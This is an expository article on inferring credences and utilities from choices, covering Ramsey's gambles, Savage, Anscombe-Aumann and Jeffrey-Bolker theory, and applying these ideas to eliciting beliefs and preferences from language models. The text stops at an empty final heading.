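# Inferring an AI system's credences and utilities from its choices

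## Credence, utility and the problem of reading both from choices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. Nobody can observe either one directly in a person or a machine, so an observer has to infer both from what the agent does and says. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later Richard Jeffrey and Donald Davidson, developed methods for finding the credences and utilities that make best sense of a person's words and actions. Researchers have recently applied versions of these methods to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. These models now help with medical, financial and legal decisions under uncertainty.

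One practical reason to separate credences from utilities is that a developer needs to know which to correct when a system makes a mistake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The system may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may assign a low utility to bothering the patient.

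### How credences and utilities combine

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, define credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. They think it at least plausible that language models have such states, but judge the evidence inconclusive. In much of the experimental work, researchers look for a number that can serve as a probability in an account of what the model does, and leave open whether it corresponds to any mental state.

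Utility, for most contemporary decision theorists, is a measure of preference and not of pleasure or money, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the agent's credence that $o$ will occur if it does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always takes the act for which this sum is highest.

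The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act is best. But knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to determine which act is best. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is better. Explaining a choice made under uncertainty therefore requires finding out how much the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well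 as which it prefers.

### One choice, two explanations

Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and orders a test for a disease. Write $p$ for the model's credence that the patient has the disease, and suppose for simplicity that only errors cost anything. Not testing risks a missed case, at an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a missed case. Testing risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of $(1-p)$ times the cost of a false alarm. The test is worthwhile when

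$$p \times \text{cost of a missed case} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

Rearranging this gives a break-even probability, which is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, uses the same threshold for referring a patient. If a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(r+1)$.

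Suppose a model orders a test for a disease. One explanation is that its credence in the disease is 0.2 and it counts a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for not testing and 0.8 for testing. Another explanation is that its credence is 0.6 and it counts the two errors as equally bad, which makes the expected loss 0.6 for not testing and 0.4 for testing. On the first explanation, the model thinks the patient is probably healthy but tests as a precaution, while on the second it thinks the patient is probably ill and gives missed cases no extra weight. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that different losses can explain the same choice under different subjective probabilities.

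Observing decisions about more patients does not by itself remove the difficulty. The rule is to test whenever the odds of disease, $p/(1-p)$, multiplied by $r$ exceed 1, so multiplying the odds by five for every patient and dividing $r$ by five leaves every decision unchanged. The altered credences could arise naturally, because by Bayes' rule a model that started with five times the odds of disease and read each record in the same way would arrive at them. Even after watching ten thousand such decisions, an interpreter might not know whether the model thinks the disease is common or thinks missing it is very bad.

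To infer credence or utility from choices, an interpreter has to fix the other by some other means. Ramsey used gambles whose stakes the experimenter controls. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a related approach to screening for chronic kidney disease. They tell the model that a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, with $r$ set at 2, 4, 9 or 19, so the model should order the test when its credence that the patient has the disease exceeds 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. If a model declines the test for some patient at $r = 2$ and orders it at $r = 4$, its credence for that patient should lie between 20% and 33.3%. This inference requires the model to adopt the ratio in its instructions, and an interpreter has to check that it does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues fix credence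 instead. They ask the model separately for its probability, treat the answer as its credence, and infer its utilities from its decisions. Their method assumes that the model reports its credence honestly and accurately.

### From a good description to a belief

In principle, a rich enough set of preferences would determine both an agent's credences and its utilities. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities. One typical condition is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The theorems differ in how precisely they determine the credences and utilities. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, the preferences determine a single probability function and a utility scale that is fixed except for its zero and unit. But Savage's agent must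 have preferences among acts that nobody could perform, including, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an act that yields bliss for everyone even in a world where a meteor has wiped out the human race. The record of any actual agent's choices, and certainly one decision about one patient, provides far fewer preferences than the theorem requires.

A theorem of this kind shows that an agent *can* be described as having certain credences. To conclude that it really has them, one can appeal to interpretationism, the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that attributing them explains and predicts well. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* associates one version of this view with Davidson and David Lewis. On that version, an interpreter who knows that an agent's preferences meet the theorem's conditions can deduce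 its degrees of belief and desire, because having them consists only in fitting the description. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reject this argument, and philosophers still dispute whether fitting the description is enough for having the beliefs and desires.

### How a language model produces a choice

Davidson's interpreter starts without knowing the speaker's language. Someone interpreting a language model already knows the language, but the speaker is unusual, so they need a few facts about how these systems produce answers from the start.

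A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. The result is the next-token probability, the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. The software then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the draw is. With only two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token comes up about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it comes up almost every time.

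A single answer is therefore one sample from the answers the model could give. The model that ordered the test might decline it on the next run, given the same record and instructions, even if its credences and utilities haven't changed.

At any given moment, the only text a model has to go on is in its context window, which holds instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Two runs of one model share their weights, the numbers fixed in training, but may differ in everything in the window. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the model from an instance of it, meaning the weights together with a particular text. This partly helps the interpreter. Asking a person for a probability can alter what that person does next, but an interpreter can ask a model for a probability in one window and a choice in another, so that neither answer influences the other. Yamin and colleagues do this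 in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes asking the model the same probability question five times per case, in a separate context, and averaging the replies.

Developers first train a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results. This later stage, called post-training, can change how the model talks about uncertainty without changing its behavior in the same way. Yamin and colleagues warn that it may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

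Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is sampled too, so it can differ between runs and lead to different answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about an uncertain fact five times for each of 30 cases in each of three fields, then collected several probability estimates that continued from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the estimates for a given case. An instance that has finished reasoning may therefore have a fairly settled credence, even though credences vary across the model's possible runs.

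### What an interpreter can collect

Elicitation is any procedure for obtaining a probability, ranking or choice from a model, and the data it yields come in four kinds.

Token probabilities are the evidence closest to a model's internal computation. If a model is asked whether a patient has a disease, an interpreter can look up the probability of "yes" as the next token. If the model is asked whether to order a test, the same lookup gives the probability of a choice, which is different from the probability of an answer about the disease. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read the token scores directly from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For proprietary models, whose workings the companies hide, they sample the choice repeatedly and estimate its probability from the frequencies.

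A stated probability is a number that a model writes when asked how likely something is. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, the prompt includes the evidence and the event but leaves out actions and payoffs, to elicit belief without desire. The stated probability is the most direct evidence available about credence, but it is still text that the model has produced, like any other.

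Researchers can rank a model's preferences by repeatedly asking it which of two things it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025 under the name "utility engineering". Yamin and colleagues cite as an example the choice between a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. A ranking of outcomes that are certain to occur gives evidence only about the model's utilities. To learn about its credences as well, the interpreter must include items whose value depends on an uncertain fact.

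Bets and other decisions depend on both credence and utility, which makes them informative but hard to interpret. An experimenter can present the same decision in many forms. For a credence threshold of 1/6, the recipe in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* gives an intervention that costs 100 and averts a loss of 600, a bet that risks 100 to win 500, or a statement that one error is five times as bad as the other. An agent that maximizes expected value treats all of these alike and uses a threshold of 1/6 in each, as in the first explanation of the medical test.

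### Choices with noise

If an interpreter assumed that a model always takes the best option, a single reversed answer would refute every assignment of credences and utilities, and sampling makes reversed answers almost certain. The usual remedy is a noisy choice rule, on which better options are chosen more often, but not always. The standard version is the logit rule of the economist Daniel McFadden, on which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility divided by a noise parameter $\beta$:

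$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp(EU(a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(EU(a')/\beta)}$$

The agent nearly always takes the best option when $\beta$ is close to zero and picks almost at random when $\beta$ is very large. Under the first explanation of the medical test, testing is better than not testing by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the model should order the test about 88% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1 and about 55% with $\beta$ at 1. The second explanation predicts the same frequencies because the advantage is again 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Even an unlimited number of repetitions with this patient would therefore not distinguish the two explanations.

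The choice rule adds another ambiguity, because doubling both $\beta$ and every cost leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* Yamin and colleagues therefore set $\beta$ to 1 and report only ratios, such as the cost of a missed case relative to that of a false alarm.

McFadden's formula is also the softmax, with expected utility in place of the token score and $\beta$ in place of the temperature. Buchanan and Foster use this match when they have a model choose between investments by producing a single token, and treat the scores of the option labels as a measure of utility. The two formulas match exactly, but this does not show that the scores measure how good the options are. Buchanan and Foster have to assume that a label's score rises linearly with the utility of the option it stands for, and they found that changing an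 option's position in the menu could change the value the model attached to it. The match also holds only when the model answers in one token. When a model reasons first, the probability of its final choice is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, so it cannot be read from any single set of scores.

If the noise parameter $\beta$ is free, an interpreter can also attribute any choice they can't otherwise explain to chance, and a large enough $\beta$ will fit nearly any record of choices while predicting almost nothing. A fitted set of credences and utilities is therefore credible only to the extent that it predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

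## How Ramsey measures belief and desire with gambles

Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, shows how to measure an agent's utilities without first knowing its credences, and then how to use the utilities to find the credences.

One of Ramsey's examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the two roads is probably the right one. Someone across the fields knows the way, and the more confident the traveller is, the less far they would walk to ask. Suppose that arriving directly has a utility of 10, ending up in the wrong place has a utility of 0, and the longest detour the traveller would make to ask lowers their utility by 3. Asking then guarantees a utility of 7. Since the traveller is indifferent between asking and not asking at that distance, taking the road without asking must also have an expected utility of 7, so their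 credence that it is the right road is 0.7. But this calculation requires knowing the three utilities.

The traditional method used sums of money instead of utilities. Ramsey thought it basically sound but inexact, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, and because some people enjoy or dislike betting. Suppose someone's utility for money is the square root of the amount in pounds, and their credence in rain is 0.5. A ticket that pays £100 if it rains has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so they would exchange it for £25. Dividing £25 by £100 would put their credence at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

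Ramsey also assumes that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew this was not true in general, but thought it close enough to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is in physics. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott, 2017) reconstructs the method, much of which Ramsey left unexplained. On Elliott's reading, the assumption only has to hold for choices people make after reflection, when they are neither drunk nor distressed.

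### Finding a credence of one half

The value of a gamble such as "$b$ if $h$, $c$ if not" depends on both the agent's credence in $h$ and the utilities of $b$ and $c$. Ramsey therefore looks for a proposition whose credence he can establish before he knows any utilities.

Let $h$ be the proposition that a coin will land heads, and suppose the agent prefers $b$ to $c$. The experimenter offers a choice between "$b$ if $h$, $c$ if not" and its mirror image, "$c$ if $h$, $b$ if not". If the agent is indifferent, and $x$ is its credence in $h$, then

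$$x\,U(b) + (1-x)\,U(c) = x\,U(c) + (1-x)\,U(b),$$

which rearranges to $(2x-1)(U(b)-U(c)) = 0$. Since $b$ and $c$ differ in utility, $x$ must be one half. If the agent thought heads more likely than tails, it would prefer the gamble that gives $b$ on heads.

This reasoning fails if the truth of the proposition changes how good the outcomes are. Elliott's example is a choice between a puppy and a kitten, where the proposition is that puppies spread disease and kittens do not. Suppose the puppy has a utility of 10 if the proposition is false but only 6 if it is true, and the kitten has a utility of 2 either way. If the agent's credence in the proposition is $x$, the gamble "puppy if true, kitten if false" has an expected utility of $2 + 4x$, and "kitten if true, puppy if false" has an expected utility of $10 - 8x$. The agent is indifferent between them when $x$ is two thirds, so an experimenter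 who inferred a credence of one half from that indifference would be wrong.

Ramsey therefore requires the proposition to be ethically neutral. A proposition is ethically neutral for an agent if adding its truth or its falsity to any outcome that leaves it open makes no difference to how much the agent values that outcome. The term has nothing to do with morality. In the 1950s Davidson, Sidney Siegel and Patrick Suppes looked for such a proposition in the laboratory. They used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, since few people would care which came up.

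### Building a utility scale

With a neutral proposition $h$ of credence one half, the experimenter can compare differences in utility. Take any four outcomes and ask whether the agent is indifferent between "$o_1$ if $h$, $o_4$ if not" and "$o_2$ if $h$, $o_3$ if not". Every utility in the comparison has the same weight of one half, so the weights cancel and indifference means that

$$U(o_1) + U(o_4) = U(o_2) + U(o_3), \quad\text{or}\quad U(o_1) - U(o_2) = U(o_3) - U(o_4).$$

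The agent has thus revealed that the step from $o_2$ to $o_1$ is as large as the step from $o_4$ to $o_3$.

For the traveller, let $b$ be arriving directly, $c$ ending up in the wrong place, and $a$ arriving after the detour. The experimenter can give $b$ the value 10 and $c$ the value 0, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. An outcome that the traveller finds exactly as good as a toss-up between $b$ and $c$ then has the value 5. A toss-up between that outcome and $b$ is worth 7.5, and further toss-ups between outcomes already on the scale give 6.25, 6.875 and 7.1875. If the traveller ranks $a$ above the outcome worth 6.875 and below the one worth 7.1875, the experimenter knows its value to within about a third of a point. More halvings would bring the estimate as close to the true value of 7 as the experimenter likes.

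### From utilities to credences

Now let $p$ be any proposition, such as that the traveller has picked the right road. The experimenter looks for an outcome $a$ that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble "$b$ if $p$, $c$ if not". If $x$ is the agent's credence in $p$, then $U(a) = x\,U(b) + (1-x)\,U(c)$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{U(a) - U(c)}{U(b) - U(c)} = \frac{7 - 0}{10 - 0} = 0.7.$$

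The arbitrary choice of scale does not affect the answer. Doubling every utility and adding 30 gives 44, 50 and 30, and (44 − 30) / (50 − 30) is still 0.7.

Ramsey requires here that $b$ include the truth of $p$ and $c$ its falsity, so $p$ need not be ethically neutral. Arriving directly includes having picked the right road, so any satisfaction the traveller takes in having been right is already part of the 10.

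The measured credence must also be the same whichever outcomes the experimenter uses. With a credence of 0.7, a gamble on $p$ between outcomes worth 24 and 4 should be worth 18. If the agent finds it exactly as good as something worth 14, the formula gives a credence of 0.5 rather than 0.7, so no single number describes the agent's confidence in $p$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that the definition also assumes that the credences in $p$ and its negation add up to 1.

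Ramsey uses gambles with three outcomes to define the credence in $p$ given $q$, which is roughly the odds at which the agent would bet on $p$ if the bet were cancelled whenever $q$ was false. He argues that credences measured this way obey the laws of probability. He adds that someone who broke those laws would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### Rationality and richness

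Ramsey lists eight conditions and states, without proof, that preferences meeting them can be put on a utility scale. The table paraphrases the conditions, following Elliott's reconstruction.

| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. There is an ethically neutral proposition of credence one half. | Richness |
| 2. All such propositions give the same results in gambles, and equal differences in value agree with the order of preference. | Consistency |
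| 3. Indifference is transitive. | Consistency |
| 4. Equality of differences is transitive. | Consistency |
| 5. For any three outcomes, there is a fourth as far from the first as the other two are from each other. | Richness |
| 6. Any two outcomes have another exactly halfway between them. | Richness |
| 7. Preferences are continuous. Ramsey barely explains this, but it probably means that every gamble has an outcome exactly as good. | Richness |
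| 8. No outcome is infinitely better than another. | Limits on value |

Conditions 2 to 4 are the plausible requirements of rationality, and they must hold for anyone whose preferences fit Ramsey's scale. Transitive indifference is demanding even for a sensible person, who might not taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee but would taste a thousand. Condition 8 is less clearly a requirement of rationality, since a person might hold that no amount of money could compensate for a death.

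The richness conditions specify which options must exist, and together they require infinitely many outcomes. An agent can care about only three outcomes without making a mistake, but an experimenter can't measure its credences precisely by this method. If the experimenter could compare the gamble on the road only with the outcomes worth 6.875 and 7.1875, they could conclude only that the traveller's credence was between about 0.69 and 0.72.

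Violating condition 1 is not a sign of irrationality either, and Elliott sees no good reason to believe that most people satisfy it. This is a problem for Ramsey because he was trying to define degrees of belief as well as measure them. On his account, people for whom no proposition is ethically neutral would apparently have no degrees of belief. A few years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he stopped treating subjective probability as a psychological quantity and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

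### Do ethically neutral propositions exist?

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that almost nothing is ethically neutral for anyone. He did not care whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head was even, but he would have cared if he had bet money on it. Elliott thinks this objection fails against Ramsey's own definition, which compares pairs of possible worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true, so the bettor receives the same money in both. But the definition relies on logical atomism, Wittgenstein's theory that every possible world is built from basic facts that can vary independently. Most philosophers now reject that theory, and without it there may be no such pairs of worlds.

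Richard Bradley's definition avoids logical atomism. It counts a proposition as neutral if adding its truth or falsity to any other proposition compatible with both makes no difference to the agent. Elliott objects that "the coin lands heads" fails this test because of propositions like "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins". Adding heads to this proposition makes it excellent news, while adding tails makes it bad news. A similar example exists for every proposition that could be either true or false, so nothing is even approximately neutral on Bradley's definition.

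Limiting the comparison to the outcomes that appear in the gambles rules out the example, but then someone has to show that a neutral proposition exists for those outcomes. Elliott avoids the need for neutrality by changing Ramsey's mirrored gambles. Ramsey puts the same two outcomes in both gambles, while Elliott gives the second gamble different outcomes that the agent values the same as those in the first.

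In the pet example, a puppy is worth 6 if puppies spread disease and 10 if they don't, and a kitten is worth 2 either way. Suppose adding some money to the first outcome raises its value to 10, so that the agent is indifferent between a puppy plus the money in a world where puppies spread disease and a puppy alone in a world where they don't. The experimenter then offers a choice between "puppy and money if the proposition is true, kitten if false" and "kitten if true, puppy if false". If $x$ is the agent's credence that puppies spread disease, the agent is indifferent when $10x + 2(1-x) = 2x + 10(1-x)$, which holds only when $x$ is one half. The agent still cares whether puppies spread disease, but the money makes up for the puppy's lower value if they do.

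Elliott proves that this revised test is enough to build the utility scale and then the credences. He replaces Ramsey's assumption of a neutral proposition with a much safer one, that there are enough pairs of equally good outcomes that differ over some proposition of credence one half. For example, the two outcomes in a pair could be worlds that differ only in how a coin landed long ago, when nobody was watching and nothing depended on it. He accepts that some outcomes may have no such partner, and then the method would leave some utilities and credences unmeasured or confined to a range.

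Elliott's conditions allow the resulting credences to violate the laws of probability. An agent could meet all the conditions and still be more confident that a card is the ace of spades than that it is a spade. Elliott considers this an advantage, since ordinary people probably have incoherent credences. But he admits that the method still requires infinitely many comparisons between outcomes too detailed for anyone to imagine, and that a person's beliefs may change before the experimenter finishes.

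### What Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann, changed

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) reverses Ramsey's order by finding credences before utilities. Savage separates states of the world, which the agent does not control, from outcomes, and treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows must think rain is more likely than snow. To turn such comparisons into numbers, the agent can compare rain with a series of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the agent considers them all equally likely, prefers a bet on rain to a bet on 716 of them, and prefers a bet on 717 of them to a bet on rain, its credence in rain is between 0.699 and 0.701.

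Savage doesn't need an ethically neutral proposition, but he has to assume that an outcome is equally good in every state. Elliott points out that a swim in the sea would then be as desirable on a cold day, or after reports of shark attacks, as on any other day. Savage also needs the impossible acts described earlier, which produce the same outcome in every state.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the measurement in 1963 by allowing gambles with known chances. They distinguished roulette lotteries, in which everyone agrees on the probabilities, from horse lotteries, in which people may disagree. If an agent finds $a$ exactly as good as a 70% chance of $b$ and a 30% chance of $c$, then $a$ has a utility of 7 on a scale where $c$ is 0 and $b$ is 10. If it also finds $a$ exactly as good as "$b$ if this horse wins, $c$ if not", its credence that the horse will win is 0.7. This method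 works with only a few states, and it uses a roulette wheel instead of searching for a proposition with credence one half. It requires the agent to accept the stated chances, and it keeps Savage's assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state.

### When utilities depend on the state

Aumann himself questioned this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Suppose the man's credence that she will live is 0.5, but he would enjoy money more if she did, so that a dollar has a utility of 4 if she lives and 1 if she dies. The table leaves out the value of her survival itself, because he can't affect the operation and her survival therefore adds the same amount to the value of every ticket.

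| Ticket | Credence 0.5, a dollar worth 4 if she lives and 1 if she dies | Credence 0.8, a dollar worth 1 either way |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if she lives | 200 | 80 |
| $100 if she dies | 50 | 20 |
| $100 if a fair coin lands heads | 125 | 50 |
| $30 if she lives, $80 if she dies | 100 | 40 |

Every number in the middle column is two and a half times the number to its right, and the same would be true of any other ticket that paid money. The two accounts therefore predict the same choices. Comparing his bet on her survival with a roulette wheel does not help, because on both accounts he finds the bet as good as an 80% chance of $100. Anscombe and Aumann's method would give him a credence of 0.8, but only because it assumes that money is worth the same to him in both states. Multiplying his odds on her survival by four and making money equally valuable in both states leaves every choice unchanged,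 which is the same problem as with the medical test in the previous section.

Some philosophers would ask whether the two columns describe different states of mind or the same one in different ways. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that accounts with very different credences can describe the same state of mind, but that not all accounts that fit the same preferences are psychologically equivalent. Here the difference seems real, because on one account the man is fairly confident that his wife will live, and on the other he thinks her chances are even.

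Ramsey's method can tell the two apart because its outcomes include whether the man's wife lives. The experimenter would offer him a choice between two gambles on a neutral coin. In the first, his wife lives and he receives $25 if the coin lands heads, and she dies and he receives nothing if it lands tails. In the second, she lives and he receives nothing on heads, and she dies and he receives $100 on tails. He will be indifferent if a dollar is worth four times as much to him when she lives, and he will prefer the second gamble if a dollar is worth the same to him either way.

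An experimenter can't make a woman's survival depend on a coin toss. Ramsey imagined that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince the subject of it, but Jeffrey objected that a subject who was convinced would no longer have the beliefs the experimenter wanted to measure. Bradley suggests asking people to choose as if the options were real while keeping their other beliefs fixed. The experimenter would then learn what the man says he would choose in a situation he will never face.

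## How Jeffrey and Bolker derive probabilities from preferences among propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey avoided impossible gambles by leaving gambles out of the theory. His agent ranks propositions by how much it would like to learn that they are true. A man can compare the news that his wife will live with the news that he will receive $100, without imagining that anyone could make her survival depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey thought the theory's main strength was that it didn't need gambles or any other causal idea. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes him on this, along with Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who supplied the theory's axioms. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they believe cannot occur.

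Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble in which the weather will be fine tomorrow if a coin lands heads. To rank this gamble, people have to imagine that the coin controls the weather. Ranking propositions instead lets them keep all their actual beliefs about what causes what.

Jeffrey also gave up Savage's division between acts, states and outcomes. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome points out that how good a swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on whether she drowns. For Jeffrey, swimming, getting cramp and drowning are all propositions, and the agent assigns each a credence and a desirability.

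### Desirability as an average

The desirability of a proposition measures how much the agent would welcome its being true. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, the desirability of "$A$ or $B$" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{des}(A \lor B) = \frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A) + P(B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Let $A$ be swimming and getting cramp, with probability 0.05 and desirability −10, and let $B$ be swimming without cramp, with probability 0.45 and desirability 5. The desirability of swimming is then (−0.5 + 2.25) / 0.5 = 3.5. The formula divides by 0.5, the probability that she swims, because learning that she will swim rules out the cases in which she doesn't and makes the chance of cramp 10%.

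Ramsey's experimenter could give any two outcomes equal weight by making them depend on a coin toss. In Jeffrey's theory, the weights always come from the agent's own credences, so a ranking of propositions contains information about those credences.

A person can rank two acts differently as news than as choices. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each receive 5 if you both act nicely and 1 if you both act nastily. If only one of you acts nastily, that one receives 7 and the other nothing. Suppose you are 90% confident that your twin will do whatever you do. The news that you will act nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the news that you will act nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your act has no influence on your twin's, and whatever she does, you receive more by acting nastily. Most people conclude that a self-interested player should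 act nastily. Broome therefore uses Jeffrey's theory to assess how good a prospect is, not to determine what to choose. If an interpreter assumed that a player who acts nastily also prefers the news that they will do so, the interpreter would get the player's desirabilities wrong, and then their credences too.

### From desirabilities to credences

A tautology, such as "either it will rain or it will not", tells the agent nothing new. If its desirability is 0, good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. Since "$A$ or not-$A$" is a tautology, the averaging formula gives

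$$P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A) + P(\neg A)\,\mathrm{des}(\neg A) = 0,$$

and therefore, if $\mathrm{des}(A)$ is not 0,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} = -\frac{\mathrm{des}(\neg A)}{\mathrm{des}(A)}.$$

Ramsey's traveller valued arriving directly at 10, ending up in the wrong place at 0, and setting off without asking at 7. Measured from 7, the news that the road is right has a desirability of 3, and the news that it is wrong has −7. The odds that the road is right are therefore 7 to 3, a credence of 0.7, which Ramsey's method also gives. The more confident the traveller already is, the less good news raises their prospects and the more bad news lowers them.

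This calculation needs the sizes of the desirabilities, but a ranking gives only their order. Ramsey found the sizes with a neutral coin. Jeffrey and Bolker had to infer what they could about the sizes from how the agent ranks "or" propositions.

### Averaging and impartiality

Under the averaging axiom, if $A$ and $B$ are incompatible and an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, it must rank "$A$ or $B$" between them. If it is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, it must also be indifferent between either of them and "$A$ or $B$". In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum should rank visiting one or the other between the two. Broome considers this axiom much weaker than the independence axiom of other theories, which applies to mixtures with any probabilities an experimenter chooses.

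The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose a woman is waiting for a letter that may bring a raffle prize, a lottery prize or a bill. Each prize has a desirability of 4 for her, and the bill has a desirability of −2. Her credences are 0.3 in the raffle prize, 0.1 in the lottery prize and 0.3 in the bill. The news that the letter contains the raffle prize or the bill has a desirability of 1, while the news that it contains the lottery prize or the bill has a desirability of −0.5. She prefers the news about the raffle because she thinks that prize is more likely. If she were indifferent between the two pieces of news, she would have to consider the prizes equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer if another item replaces the bill, provided she doesn't like that item exactly as much as the prizes.

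An agent can satisfy averaging but violate impartiality. The woman might be indifferent between "raffle prize or bill" and "lottery prize or bill", but prefer "raffle prize or wedding invitation" to "lottery prize or wedding invitation". Each of these four propositions could still rank between its parts, but no single pair of probabilities for the prizes would explain both answers. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker therefore considers averaging alone too general for decision theory.

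Broome objects that the justification for impartiality is circular. The reason to expect the letter test to work is that the desirability of an "or" proposition is a probability-weighted average, but the axioms are supposed to establish this. He finds the same fault in one of Savage's axioms.

### What Bolker proved

Bolker published the underlying mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). He assumes that the agent can compare any two propositions and that the comparisons are transitive and continuous and satisfy the averaging and impartiality conditions.

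The propositions must also form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra that contains $A$ and $B$ also contains "not-$A$" and "$A$ or $B$". Completeness extends this to "or" propositions with infinitely many incompatible parts. The algebra is atomless if every proposition except a contradiction divides into more specific ones. For example, swimming divides into swimming with and without cramp, swimming with cramp divides according to whether the swimmer drowns, and so on without end. The agent doesn't rank contradictions.

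Bolker proved from these assumptions that at least one pair of probability and desirability functions, related by the averaging formula, fits the ranking. This means that the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when $\mathrm{des}(A)$ is greater than $\mathrm{des}(B)$.

Endless division lets an interpreter compare probabilities by counting. Suppose the raffle prize divides into three cases that the woman finds exactly as desirable as the lottery prize. If the letter test shows that each case is as probable as the lottery prize, the raffle prize must be three times as probable. Finer divisions would give other ratios to any precision. But the test works only for equally desirable propositions.

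Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, finds completeness, atomlessness and continuity less compelling than transitivity as requirements of rationality, because they seem meant to make the resulting numbers well behaved. He also notes that Jeffrey put the axioms late in his book and never explicitly stated the theorem, which Hájek attributes to Jeffrey's view that probabilities and desirabilities are more basic than preferences.

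### Different credences, same ranking

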